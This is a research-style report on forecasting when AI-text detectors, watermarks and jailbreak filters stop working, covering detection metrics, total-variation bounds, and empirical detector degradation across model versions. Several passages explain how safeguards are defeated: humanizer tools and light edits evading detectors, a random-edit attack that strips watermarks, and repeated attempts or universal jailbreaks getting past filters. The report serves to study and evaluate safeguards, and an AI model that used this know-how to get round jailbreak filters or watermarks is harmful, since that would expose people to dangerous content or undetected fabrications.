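# Forecasting when detection-based AI safeguards stop working

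## What these safeguards are and what counts as failure

A detection-based safeguard classifies the inputs or outputs of AI systems, for example as AI-made or human-made, or as harmful or harmless, and acts on the result. Three kinds are widely used: classifiers that recognise AI-made content, watermarks hidden in that content, and jailbreak filters that block harmful exchanges with a chatbot. Each relies on a measurable difference between the classes, and that difference can shrink or shift after the safeguard is deployed. Predicting when a safeguard will stop working requires a measure of how well it works today and a definition of when it has failed.

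### The three families

Classifiers for AI-made content look for unintended traces left by the generator, the AI model that produced the text, image, audio or video. In *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way …*, the statistician Tewari (2025) describes two ways to build one for text. A developer can train a model on many examples labelled as human or AI, as with spam filters. A developer with access to the generator can instead compute the probability that it assigns to a passage's exact sequence of words; an unusually high probability suggests that the generator wrote the passage. Image classifiers examine noise patterns and other irregularities in the pixels. InfoQ (2026) describes one that Google offers to businesses for uses such as detecting insurance fraud.

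Schools and universities use text classifiers to screen student work. In the autumn of 2024, Washington State University ran 148,547 assessments through a detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-software company. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, calculated that wrongly flagging 1% of them would have produced about 1,485 false flags. This is the most that a 1% error rate could produce, because it assumes that students wrote every assessment themselves. A flagged student may face a misconduct hearing, while a student whose AI-written essay is missed gets credit for work they did not do. Outside education, the accused may have no hearing at all. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the blogger deBoer describes a reader accusing him of using AI in an old post because Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled part of it fully AI-written. He knew he had written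 it himself but had no way to convince anyone else.

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator puts into its output so that a matching detector can find it. Google's version, SynthID, marks images, audio, video and text. Since October 2026, anyone has been able to upload a photo, video or audio file to a public website and check it for SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). A mark is strong evidence that AI made or edited the file, but its absence shows little because many generators don't embed one. When the check goes wrong, a fabricated picture of an event can pass as news, or the public can dismiss a genuine photograph as a fake.

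A jailbreak filter checks a user's request to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or both, and blocks the exchange if it scores as harmful, for instance when someone asks for help making a weapon. The filter can fail by missing a harmful exchange, which gives dangerous instructions to someone who wanted them, or by raising a false alarm, such as blocking a nurse who has a good reason to ask about a lethal dose. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms affects many of them. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand blocks 10,000 out of every ten million.

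### Measuring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector flags the item. Two rates describe the result. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the things a detector should catch that it does catch. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags. With *s* for the score and *τ* for the threshold:

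TPR(*τ*) = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ* | AI-made)  and  FPR(*τ*) = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ* | human-made)

Raising a detector's threshold lowers both the share of AI-made items it catches and the share of human-made items it wrongly flags, or leaves one of them unchanged, so an operator accepts more misses to get fewer false accusations. The same trade-off applies to a jailbreak filter, with "harmful" and "harmless" in place of "AI-made" and "human-made".

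AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen human-made one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Researchers like it because it needs no choice of threshold, but it can make a detector look much better than it is. If the scores of human and AI texts follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a TPR of only about 30% at an FPR of 1%, and even an AUROC of 0.99 leaves roughly one AI text in six undetected at that FPR. Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, note that some researchers prefer to report TPR at a fixed FPR when a false flag hurts a person. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, turn the same idea into a procedure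 they call a policy cap. The institution decides the highest FPR it will tolerate, say 0.5%, sets each detector's threshold to respect that cap, and compares how much AI text the detectors still catch.

The chance that a flag is right depends on how common AI-made items are, as well as on the TPR and FPR. If AI wrote 5% of a journal's 10,000 submissions, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would flag 450 of the 500 AI-written papers and 95 of the 9,500 human-written ones, so about 83% of its flags would be right. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports a TPR of only 26.6% when detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models were tested on scientific abstracts that GPT-5 had rewritten. At that TPR, with the FPR still at 1%, the journal's detector would flag 133 AI-written papers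 and the same 95 human-written ones, and only about 58% of its flags would be right.

The journal might not notice. As many innocent authors complain as before, and total flags fall from 545 to 228, which an editor could easily read as a decline in AI use. Where AI use is common, checking whether the flags are right reveals even less:

| Share of items that are AI-written | Flags that are right, TPR 90% | Flags that are right, TPR 26.6% |
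|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 21% |
| 5% | 83% | 58% |
| 10% | 91% | 75% |
| 30% | 97% | 92% |

*All rows assume an FPR of 1%.*

In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) do the 90% calculation for shares of 1%, 10% and 30%. They conclude that a detector score can never prove misconduct, because no university knows the true share. This is a good argument against convicting a student on a score, but a weaker argument that the share is wholly unknowable. Nakajima and Mizuno cite population estimates, including one of at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, which narrow the range for a whole field, if not for a single class.

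### Why a detector loses power

New generators can make a detector fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. A classifier learns patterns in the output of the models in its training data, and a later model's output may have different patterns. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the inputs differ from what the detector was trained on. In this case the TPR falls while the FPR stays the same, because human writing has not changed.

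An adaptive attacker, by contrast, studies a particular safeguard and changes tactics in response to it. Companies sell "humanizer" tools that alter AI text to get it past detectors, and a guide for journalists from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) warns of tools advertised as removing SynthID marks. Evasion does not require skill. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) cites a 2024 test by Perkins and colleagues in which Turnitin's accuracy on AI text fell from 50% to 7.9% after light changes of the kind a student might think of unaided. Attackers are hard to forecast because they also respond to repairs, so a safeguard's record against people who were not trying to evade it is little guide to how well it will stop attackers.

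The FPR can also rise when the innocent inputs change. Turnitin tested its detector on 700,000 papers that students had submitted before 2019. Bassett and colleagues expect people who read a lot of AI prose to start writing like it, in which case an error rate from 2019 would understate today's false flags, though they don't measure such a rise. A change in who is writing would have a similar effect. The Mount Royal advisory cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors flagged, on average, 61.3% of English essays by non-native writers and almost none by native speakers. A journal that starts to attract more authors from abroad could therefore see more false flags even if neither the detector nor anyone's style changes.

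A safeguard can lose coverage without either measured rate changing. A watermark detector finds only content from generators that embed the mark, according to TechCabal's *What is SynthID, and how does it detect AI-generated images?* Suppose a detector recognises 99% of marked images, but only 40% of AI-made images carry a mark. It then catches just under 40% of AI-made images, while a laboratory test on marked images will still give 99%. A jailbreak filter has the same gap, because a user can switch to an unfiltered model on a private computer. Coverage can also grow. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026 and for supported audio in July, and in October it announced an extension of its labelling work to text in the European Union, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

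### Repairable failure and expiry

A fall in a safeguard's performance is repairable if retraining, patching or a new threshold can reverse it. A safeguard has expired when no fix of acceptable cost can restore the performance its use requires. A repairable fall and expiry can look identical at first.

Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment shows how much detectors depend on retraining. They had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and set every detector to an FPR of 1%. Detectors trained on the version they were tested on had a median TPR of 99.9%. Those trained on that version and all earlier ones from the same company reached 99.3%. Detectors trained only on earlier versions still did well on most new ones, but their TPR fell to 26.6% on GPT-5. A detector trained once on GPT-4 and never retrained caught at most 0.6% of rewrites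 from GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version. The GPT-5 failure could therefore be fixed if someone collected new samples and retrained the detectors. This fix can also increase false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 version-specific detectors together and flagged any abstract that set off at least one, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts.

How much error is acceptable in a detector depends on its use, so the same product can fail as a source of evidence and still be useful for prompting a conversation. Washington State cancelled its contract for Turnitin's detector in February 2026, citing false accusations and the distress they caused. In a third of its hearing-board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025, the board had found the student not responsible because the detector's output was the only evidence. Broward County's school district in Florida, which has more than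 230,000 students, uses Turnitin's detector despite knowing that such tools make mistakes. NPR (2025) reported that the district uses it to start conversations with students rather than to grade them.

What counts as failure also depends on whether "the safeguard" means one version or a product that its vendor keeps updating. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, soon after they finished with it, but the product continued. If AI and human text became statistically alike, which theorists express as a total variation distance near zero, no amount of retraining would let a detector tell them apart.

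### What counts as AI-written

Much writing now mixes human and AI work, although the examples so far have assumed that a text is one or the other. Fraser and colleagues describe a range from stories a model invents freely, through paraphrases and translations of a person's text, to human drafts that a model has polished and AI drafts that a person has corrected. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition of LLM-generated text in the research literature. One definition they quote covers any text a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a human text in which a machine corrected only a comma.

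Detectors have started to account for text that mixes human and AI writing. Pangram has a separate label for AI-assisted text, and *MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate AI editing word by word. Mixed text is still harder to classify. In the tests in *LLMTrace* (2025), accuracy was high when a model had filled gaps in a text or continued it, but fell markedly when a person had edited the result by hand.

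How AI-written text is defined can change a detector's measured performance more than a new generator does. In the earlier example of a journal with 10,000 submissions, suppose that 1,000 of the 9,500 human papers had their grammar polished by AI and that the detector flags 200 of those. If polishing is allowed, the 200 are false alarms, and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%. If any use of AI counts, the 200 are correct flags, but the other 800 polished papers become misses, so the TPR is 43% and the FPR is 1%. If an editor tightened the journal's rules halfway through a forecast period, the detector could therefore appear to fail suddenly even though its verdicts had not changed.

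### What a forecast of expiry has to state

Tewari writes that detectors are "unlikely to gain a lasting upper hand" over generators. No result could prove this wrong, because it gives no level of performance and no date. A forecast that others can score has to specify the required TPR at a stated FPR, the attacker, how the detector is maintained, the date, and what counts as AI-written. One such forecast is that on 31 December 2027, the best detector on sale will catch fewer than 80% of abstracts that a current model has rewritten in full, at an FPR of 1% on abstracts that people wrote that year without AI. This forecast assumes that the vendor may retrain the detector at will and that authors make no attempt to evade it. If authors could run their drafts through the detector before submitting, the forecast would be a different one, quite possibly with a different answer. Measuring the FPR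 is difficult in practice because it requires recent writing that is certainly human. Supervised writing sessions could supply some, but old archives can't, because their text isn't recent.

A required TPR is often the wrong measure for jailbreak filters because an attacker can try again. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and operators can ban accounts, but the average catch rate is still a poor guide to whether a determined person will get through. It is an even worse guide to whether someone will find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that defeats the safeguards across a whole range of harmful requests. A forecast for a filter is more useful if it states the minimum effort or money an attack will require, in hours or dollars. For example,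 a forecaster could predict that, until a given date, a skilled red team with no inside knowledge will need at least 1,000 hours to find a universal jailbreak while the operator patches weaker attacks as they appear.

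## What theory says about the limits of detection

The overlap between human and AI writing limits how well any detector can perform. Theorists measure the difference between two sources with the total variation distance (TV), which runs from 0, when both sources produce every text with the same probability, to 1, when no text could have come from both. In 2023, two research groups used TV to reach apparently opposite conclusions. One concluded that detection becomes unreliable as models improve, and the other that it remains possible in almost every case.

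### The ceiling on any detector

Suppose that only four texts exist, and that people and an AI model write them with these probabilities:

| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Text D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| AI model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

TV is half the sum of the differences between the rows: ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4. It also equals 1 minus the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller figure in each column, here 0.6. If both sources are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can achieve is ½(1 − TV), or 30% in this example. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that a better algorithm can approach this limit but cannot beat it, because the text does not contain the missing information.

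The link to TPR and FPR takes only a few steps. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts. Its TPR is the probability that the model writes a text in that set, and its FPR is the probability that a person does. The difference between the two is largest when the set contains exactly the texts that the model writes more often than people do. Adding any other text would raise the FPR by at least as much as the TPR, and leaving one out would lower the TPR by more than the FPR. In the example the best set is C and D, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%. The difference is 0.4, which is TV again. For every detector, therefore,

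TPR − FPR ≤ TV,  or  TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

The same inequality limits a jailbreak filter, except that an attacker can change what the harmful requests look like.

A bound on AUROC follows, because the curve whose area it measures plots TPR against FPR and can rise neither above FPR + TV nor above 1. The sloping part of this ceiling covers an area of (1 − TV²)/2 and the flat part an area of TV. Together they give the bound that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved:

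AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.5 the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. At a TV of 0.1 it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than chance. Even the best possible detector may fall short of this upper bound. In the four-text example the bound is 0.82, but the best detector has an AUROC of 0.75.

Uses that require few false accusations need a much larger gap. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

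### The argument that better models end detection

Sadasivan and colleagues combined this bound with the premise that language models, because they learn by imitating human text, should imitate it more closely as they advance. TV would then fall, and the best possible detector would get worse however much its developers spent on it. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025), a later version of the argument, goes further by treating detection as a passing phase and convergence on human text as the goal of training.

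Sadasivan and colleagues proved the bound, but they acknowledge that the premise is an empirical assumption. They supported it with two experiments. In the first, small neural networks learned an artificial language of three-word sequences, for which TV can be calculated exactly, and larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with web text like its training data. They could not estimate TV over all possible texts, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the model grew.

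Sorting words into groups can hide differences between two sources but not create them. Apart from sampling error, the GPT-2 figures are therefore lower bounds on the true TV, and a drop in them does not prove that the true TV fell. Both experiments also used models trained purely to imitate, unlike today's chatbots.

As a model gets better at predicting human text, TV must eventually fall, but the guarantee is weak for long texts. *Uncertainty in Authorship* uses Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect imitator would, and it adds up over a document. The inequality guarantees a TV of at most 0.1 only if KL is at most 0.02 for the whole text, or 0.00002 per word in a text of 1,000 words. At 0.01 per word, the total is 10 and the inequality guarantees only that TV is at most about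 2.2, which tells us nothing because TV can never exceed 1. So a model can become much better at predicting the next word while its essays remain easy to recognise.

### More text separates the sources again

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied within weeks in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), observing that a detector often has more than one short text to judge. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot, for example, can collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the relevant quantity is the TV between whole collections of posts, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, unless the two sources are identical.

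A detector needs many more texts as AI and human writing become more alike. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number on the order of 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in 55% of AI texts and 45% of human ones, and the texts differ in no other way. TV is then 0.1, and a single text gives almost no evidence of its source. But a detector that counts the feature in about 320 texts from the same source can reach a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for larger and smaller gaps.

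| TV for one text | Highest possible AUROC, one text | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR, one text | Texts needed for 90% TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | about 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | about 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | about 320 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 2% | about 32,500 |

*The last column assumes independent texts and a single feature whose frequencies in the two sources lie equally far above and below 50%.*

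Much less text is enough if the difference is a phrase that only AI writes. Suppose the phrase appears in one AI text in ten. TV is again 0.1, but 22 AI texts give a 90% chance of finding the phrase at least once, with no false positives. TV alone therefore does not determine how hard detection is when there is plenty of text.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real detectors. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, doubling the independent evidence would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so the paired classifier probably had some other advantage as well. In their tests, longer passages also improved detection, even after a program had paraphrased the AI text, although paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%.

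A longer document helps in the same way as a larger collection, but less reliably. Its sentences share a topic and a style, so each new one adds less evidence than an independent text would. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a larger sample requirement for this case. Schnell notes that extra text never makes the best detector worse, but that its error may not shrink to zero without further assumptions about how the sources differ. Human-like passages also dilute the evidence. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives bounds under which a text that is half human-like must be four times as long to give the same assurance, and one that is nine-tenths human-like must be a hundred times as long.

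The two 2023 results are compatible. The first describes how detection of a fixed-length text changes as human and AI writing become more alike, and the second describes how detection changes as the text gets longer while the difference between the two kinds of writing stays fixed. Which result matters more depends on the use. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls the first result too pessimistic because it leaves out text length and the number of samples. That criticism is fair for bot accounts, which can supply many samples, but a teacher usually has one essay. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) adds that both theorems assume a single, known distribution of human writing, whereas a class has many writers and the teacher may know little about how any of them writes unaided.

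### Working back from accuracy to TV

No detector can exceed the bound, so TV ≥ TPR − FPR, and a good result proves that the sources are far apart. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, asked simply to judge who wrote a text, had a TPR of 97% at an FPR of 0.01%. TV was therefore at least about 0.97 on that test set. The FPR rests on one false flag in 9,687 human texts, but even an FPR of 0.5% would leave TV at 0.965 or more.

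This is hard to reconcile with the claim that TV is already close to zero. It does not show whether TV is falling, since TV could have dropped from 0.999. It also applies to whole documents, which averaged 751 words. If such a document has 40 independent sentences that each differ as in the 55% and 45% example, a TV of about 0.32 per sentence would give the document a TV of 0.97. Single sentences could therefore have become much harder to classify while whole documents remained easy to classify.

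The figure also covers texts pooled from many models, and one model's writing could be much closer to human writing than the rest. If such a model had supplied 5% of the AI texts and accounted for every miss, the detector would have caught only 40% of that model's texts. Differences unrelated to authorship could also inflate the figure, for instance if the human texts were older and mentioned earlier dates. Desai and colleagues tested the effect of dates by changing every year in 190 documents to 2026, and at most four of Carbon's verdicts on the prose changed.

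A poor result, by contrast, proves nothing about TV, because the detector may be at fault. Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to models released over two years. GPT-4o, from 2024, identified who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, did so with 94% accuracy. TV was the same for both models, so GPT-4o's low accuracy reflected a weak detector rather than a fundamental limit. Anyone who had inferred in 2024 that the two kinds of writing had become indistinguishable would have been wrong.

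### Why better models need not write more like people

The premise that TV falls with progress fits a base model, which learns only to predict the next word of existing text. Developers then turn it into a chatbot through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Fraser and colleagues describe as ways to make a model answer questions and follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that human raters prefer, and raters may well prefer answers that few people would write. Suppose a base model imitates people perfectly, so that TV is zero, and raters prefer half of its possible answers. If tuning makes each of those answers three times as likely relative to the others, the preferred half grows from 50% of the output to 75%, which makes the model more useful but raises TV to 0.25.

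The way a chatbot picks its words has a similar effect. Fraser and colleagues explain that common methods choose only among the more probable next words, because sampling from the whole vocabulary lets in too many bad choices. Imagine again a model that has learned to imitate human writing perfectly, but with a rule that excludes the least likely words at each step, which together have 5% of the probability. A person would use an excluded word about once in 20 words, so only 0.6% of 100-word human texts would contain none. A detector with access to the model's probabilities could flag every 100-word text without an excluded word, and would catch all of the model's texts at an FPR of 0.6%.

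Models can still be told apart from one another, which also suggests that some are not close to human writing. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so two models each within 0.1 of human writing are at most 0.2 apart, and no detector could tell their texts apart more than 60% of the time. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. At most one of these developers could therefore have models close to human writing in those genres. Opus 5.5 did much worse on other developers' models, and usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. Some models may be growing more like each other rather than more like people, perhaps because developers train them on a rival's output.

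Convergence is still possible. Developers could reward a human-like style directly, and Sadasivan and colleagues stress that their bound also covers a model that an attacker has trained to mimic a particular person or group. Human writing may also drift towards that of the models, which Geng and Poibeau expect to narrow the gap without closing it. Convergence is best seen as a possibility that depends on what developers, attackers and writers choose to do, as there is little evidence so far that it is inevitable as models improve.

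### The impossibility theorem for watermarks

A watermark avoids the problem of imitation by deliberately adding a difference. Even if a model otherwise wrote exactly as people do, the TV between its watermarked output and human writing could be close to 1. But someone may remove the difference afterwards. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any watermark can prevent this. It defines a watermark as strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits that leave the text close to the original.

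Zhang and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, an efficient attacker can turn a watermarked answer into an equally good one that the detector almost never flags. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to essentially any other.

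The attack works because the detector needs a low false positive rate (FPR). A detector that rarely flags innocent text must leave most good answers unflagged. After enough quality-preserving changes, the attacker's answer no longer depends on the original, and the detector flags it no more often than it flags innocent text. The new answer need not keep the original meaning. For example, a student who wants the same grade can submit a different essay of equal quality. The attack fails where only one good answer exists, as with some mathematical problems, but such answers can't be watermarked in the first place, because watermarking also requires more than one good answer to choose from.

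Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the attack on three text watermarks and brought average detection scores below the usual flagging threshold, with only a slight loss of quality as judged by GPT-4. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) then tested the attack's assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and got results less favourable to the attacker. After up to 1,000 changes, AI classifiers could still tell which of two starting texts each of 4,555 altered texts had come from, so the altered texts were far from independent of the originals. The best automated judge of quality also made frequent mistakes when compared with human reviewers. Across three watermarks, the attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average, but only 10.5% of the time once people had checked that the quality had survived.

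These experiments are consistent with the theorem, which concerns an attacker who can continue for long enough and judge quality correctly. They show that attackers with the tools of 2025 often could not do both. The tracing test also sets a stricter standard than an attacker has to meet, because a text can lose its watermark while keeping recognisable traces of its origin. Better models should help attackers judge quality, as Zhang and colleagues expected, so the success rates from 2025 may not last.

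The theorem does not rule out watermarks that work against weaker attackers. Its assumptions exclude attackers who can make only small edits, who cannot tell whether an edit has damaged the text, or who need to preserve the exact content, such as a fraudster with a fabricated picture of a particular event. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can still make cheating and misinformation harder, and can help developers keep AI output out of their training data.

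### Why no date follows

The TV bound limits what a detector can achieve at a given distance, but none of these theorems describes how that distance changes over time. If a user requires a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 1%, no detector can meet the requirement once TV falls below 0.79. To predict when that might happen, a forecaster would need to know how TV changes across successive generators, for texts of a fixed length and genre, measured against human writing from the same period. Schnell describes human and AI writing as two moving families of distributions, so a measurement for one model and one group of writers may not apply to the next.

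Nobody can measure TV directly for texts of realistic length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are more than 10^1,400 possible texts 300 units long, and no sample could cover them. A detector's TPR minus its FPR gives a lower bound on TV, but on full documents this bound is often too close to 1 to show a trend. For example, Nakajima and Mizuno's up-to-date detectors achieved a median TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 1%, which puts TV at 0.989 or more for at least half of the model versions they tested. The difference between human and AI text could shrink substantially at the level of sentences without a noticeable change in the bound for full documents.

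A more informative measure is how much text the best detector, retrained for each new generator, needs to reach the required TPR and FPR. Researchers can find this length by shortening the test passages until the detector fails. If 150 words were enough today and the required length doubled every year, a 750-word essay would become too short in a little over two years. If the required length stayed the same, there would be no reason to forecast expiry from convergence. The required length reflects the skill of detector developers as well as TV, but both affect how long a user can rely on a detector.

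The theorem does not establish how much work it takes to remove a watermark. Its running time depends on how quickly random changes make a text independent of its starting point, and Harel-Canada and colleagues explain that nobody can calculate this because there are too many possible texts. A forecaster can instead record how much computing time, money and human checking a successful removal takes at a stated quality, and repeat the measurement as attackers' tools improve.

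## How detectors of AI-written text have degraded

Detectors of AI-written text have become far more accurate since 2023, but a detector can still lose most of its effectiveness when a new generator appears. Retraining usually restores it, but failures caused by light editing, deliberate disguise or changes in how people write are harder to fix.

### From OpenAI's classifier to commercial detectors

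OpenAI released a free classifier for AI-written text on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own tests on English text, the classifier labelled 26% of AI-written passages and 9% of human-written ones as likely to be AI-written. At those rates, a journal with 500 AI-written papers among 10,000 submissions would get 130 correct flags and 855 wrong ones. OpenAI advised users not to base decisions mainly on the result, and warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. It withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing low accuracy, which had been a problem since release and was not the result of degradation.

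Two years later, Jabarian and Imas audited three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, and had four recent models write a counterpart to each. With its threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the generator. OriginalityAI also flagged very few human passages, but it missed 37% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4 and under 3% of those written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. How well a detector works can therefore depend heavily on which model wrote the text, even among models available at the same time.

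The audit also included an open classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, which was six years old by then. It flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written. A stricter threshold would not have made it useful. When Nakajima and Mizuno set OpenAI's GPT-2 detector to a false positive rate of 1%, it caught a median of 0.1% of the AI-rewritten abstracts in their study.

Jabarian and Imas, who declared no financial interest in any of the products, did not expect their results to last. They recommended routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks. Their audit, published in September 2025, did not include GPT-5, which had come out a month earlier.

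### What a new generator does to an existing detector

Nakajima and Mizuno tested detectors on abstracts rewritten by 23 successive model versions from OpenAI (14), Alibaba (5) and Meta (4). The original abstracts appeared between 2009 and 2018 in PNAS, a general science journal. Each version reduced an abstract to its key points and then wrote a new abstract from those points. The researchers trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell the rewrites from the originals, changing only which versions supplied the training examples. They set each detection threshold on abstracts that no detector had seen in training.

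The training data represented four ways of maintaining a detector:

| Rewrites used for training | Situation it represents | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The version being tested | Full access to the new model | Median 99.9% |
| That version and all earlier ones from the same company | Retraining as soon as a model appears | Median 99.3% |
| Earlier versions only | The wait between a release and retraining | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions; 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
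| The company's first version only | No retraining at all | At most 0.6% from GPT-5 onwards if trained on GPT-4; 86% for Qwen3.8 if trained on Qwen2.5 |

The third row matters most in practice, because a journal may receive text from a new model before anyone has collected examples of it. Detection held up on 18 versions, with a median TPR of 95.4%, and failed abruptly on two. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by Meta's next model in the study, Muse-Glimmer, released in August 2026. Detection can also recover quickly. Once the training data included GPT-5's rewrites, detectors caught 85.5% of rewrites by its successor, GPT-5.1.

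A detector's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. The detector trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, was still useful almost two years later, while a detector trained on every OpenAI model up to April 2025 failed on the company's next release. The failures coincided with the largest vocabulary changes between successive model versions.

The choice of detector or threshold does not explain the collapse. Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the test with a much simpler detector that compares only word frequencies, and it caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Allowing RoBERTa five times as many false accusations, an FPR of 5%, raised its TPR to 57.9% for GPT-5 but only 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer.

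Detectors can look more stable when tested on minor updates to one model. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on successive versions of GPT-4o. The AUROC of Binoculars, a public detector that needs no training examples, varied by only 0.03. But a steady AUROC does not make a detector usable where false accusations would do serious harm. In another of the paper's tests, Binoculars caught 36% of AI texts at an FPR of 0.1%, and a similar tool, Fast-DetectGPT, caught 0.4%.

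Detectors trained on new models can also fail on old ones. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. They compared 104 pairs of model versions, each pair from the same company but released on different dates. In 41 pairs, the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites. In 47, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites. A publisher that checks its back catalogue would need a detector that still recognises text from 2023 models, and updating the detector for the latest model could remove that ability without anyone noticing.

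### The cost of covering every model

One remedy is to use examples from every model, which Nakajima and Mizuno tried in two ways. The first was to run all 23 version-specific detectors side by side. This caught at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. The figure would have been 21% if the detectors' mistakes had been independent, so they often flagged the same human abstracts. In the journal with 500 AI-written papers among 10,000 submissions, this screen would wrongly flag about 1,130 human-written papers, and only about 31% of its flags would be right.

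A single threshold for the whole group of detectors lowered the share of human abstracts flagged to 1.1% and kept the median true positive rate at 99.3%. Almost all of the resulting loss in detection was on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, 16.4% of which the screen missed.

The second way was to train one detector on examples from all 23 versions. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed only 2.6%. Training the pooled detector on every available rewrite, instead of one per paper, did not help. A larger detector might recover some of the loss, since RoBERTa is tiny by current standards. Even so, the result shows that a detector trained only on a new model can work well while one trained on many models still misses much of the new model's text.

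### Pangram's record

Institutions already act on results from the detector Pangram. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used it to screen every submission to one of its tracks and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites from each model version. It flagged one human abstract. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for rewrites by GPT-5 to 79.8% for those by Muse-Glimmer and averaged about 32%, even with "AI-assisted" labels counted as detections. The miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

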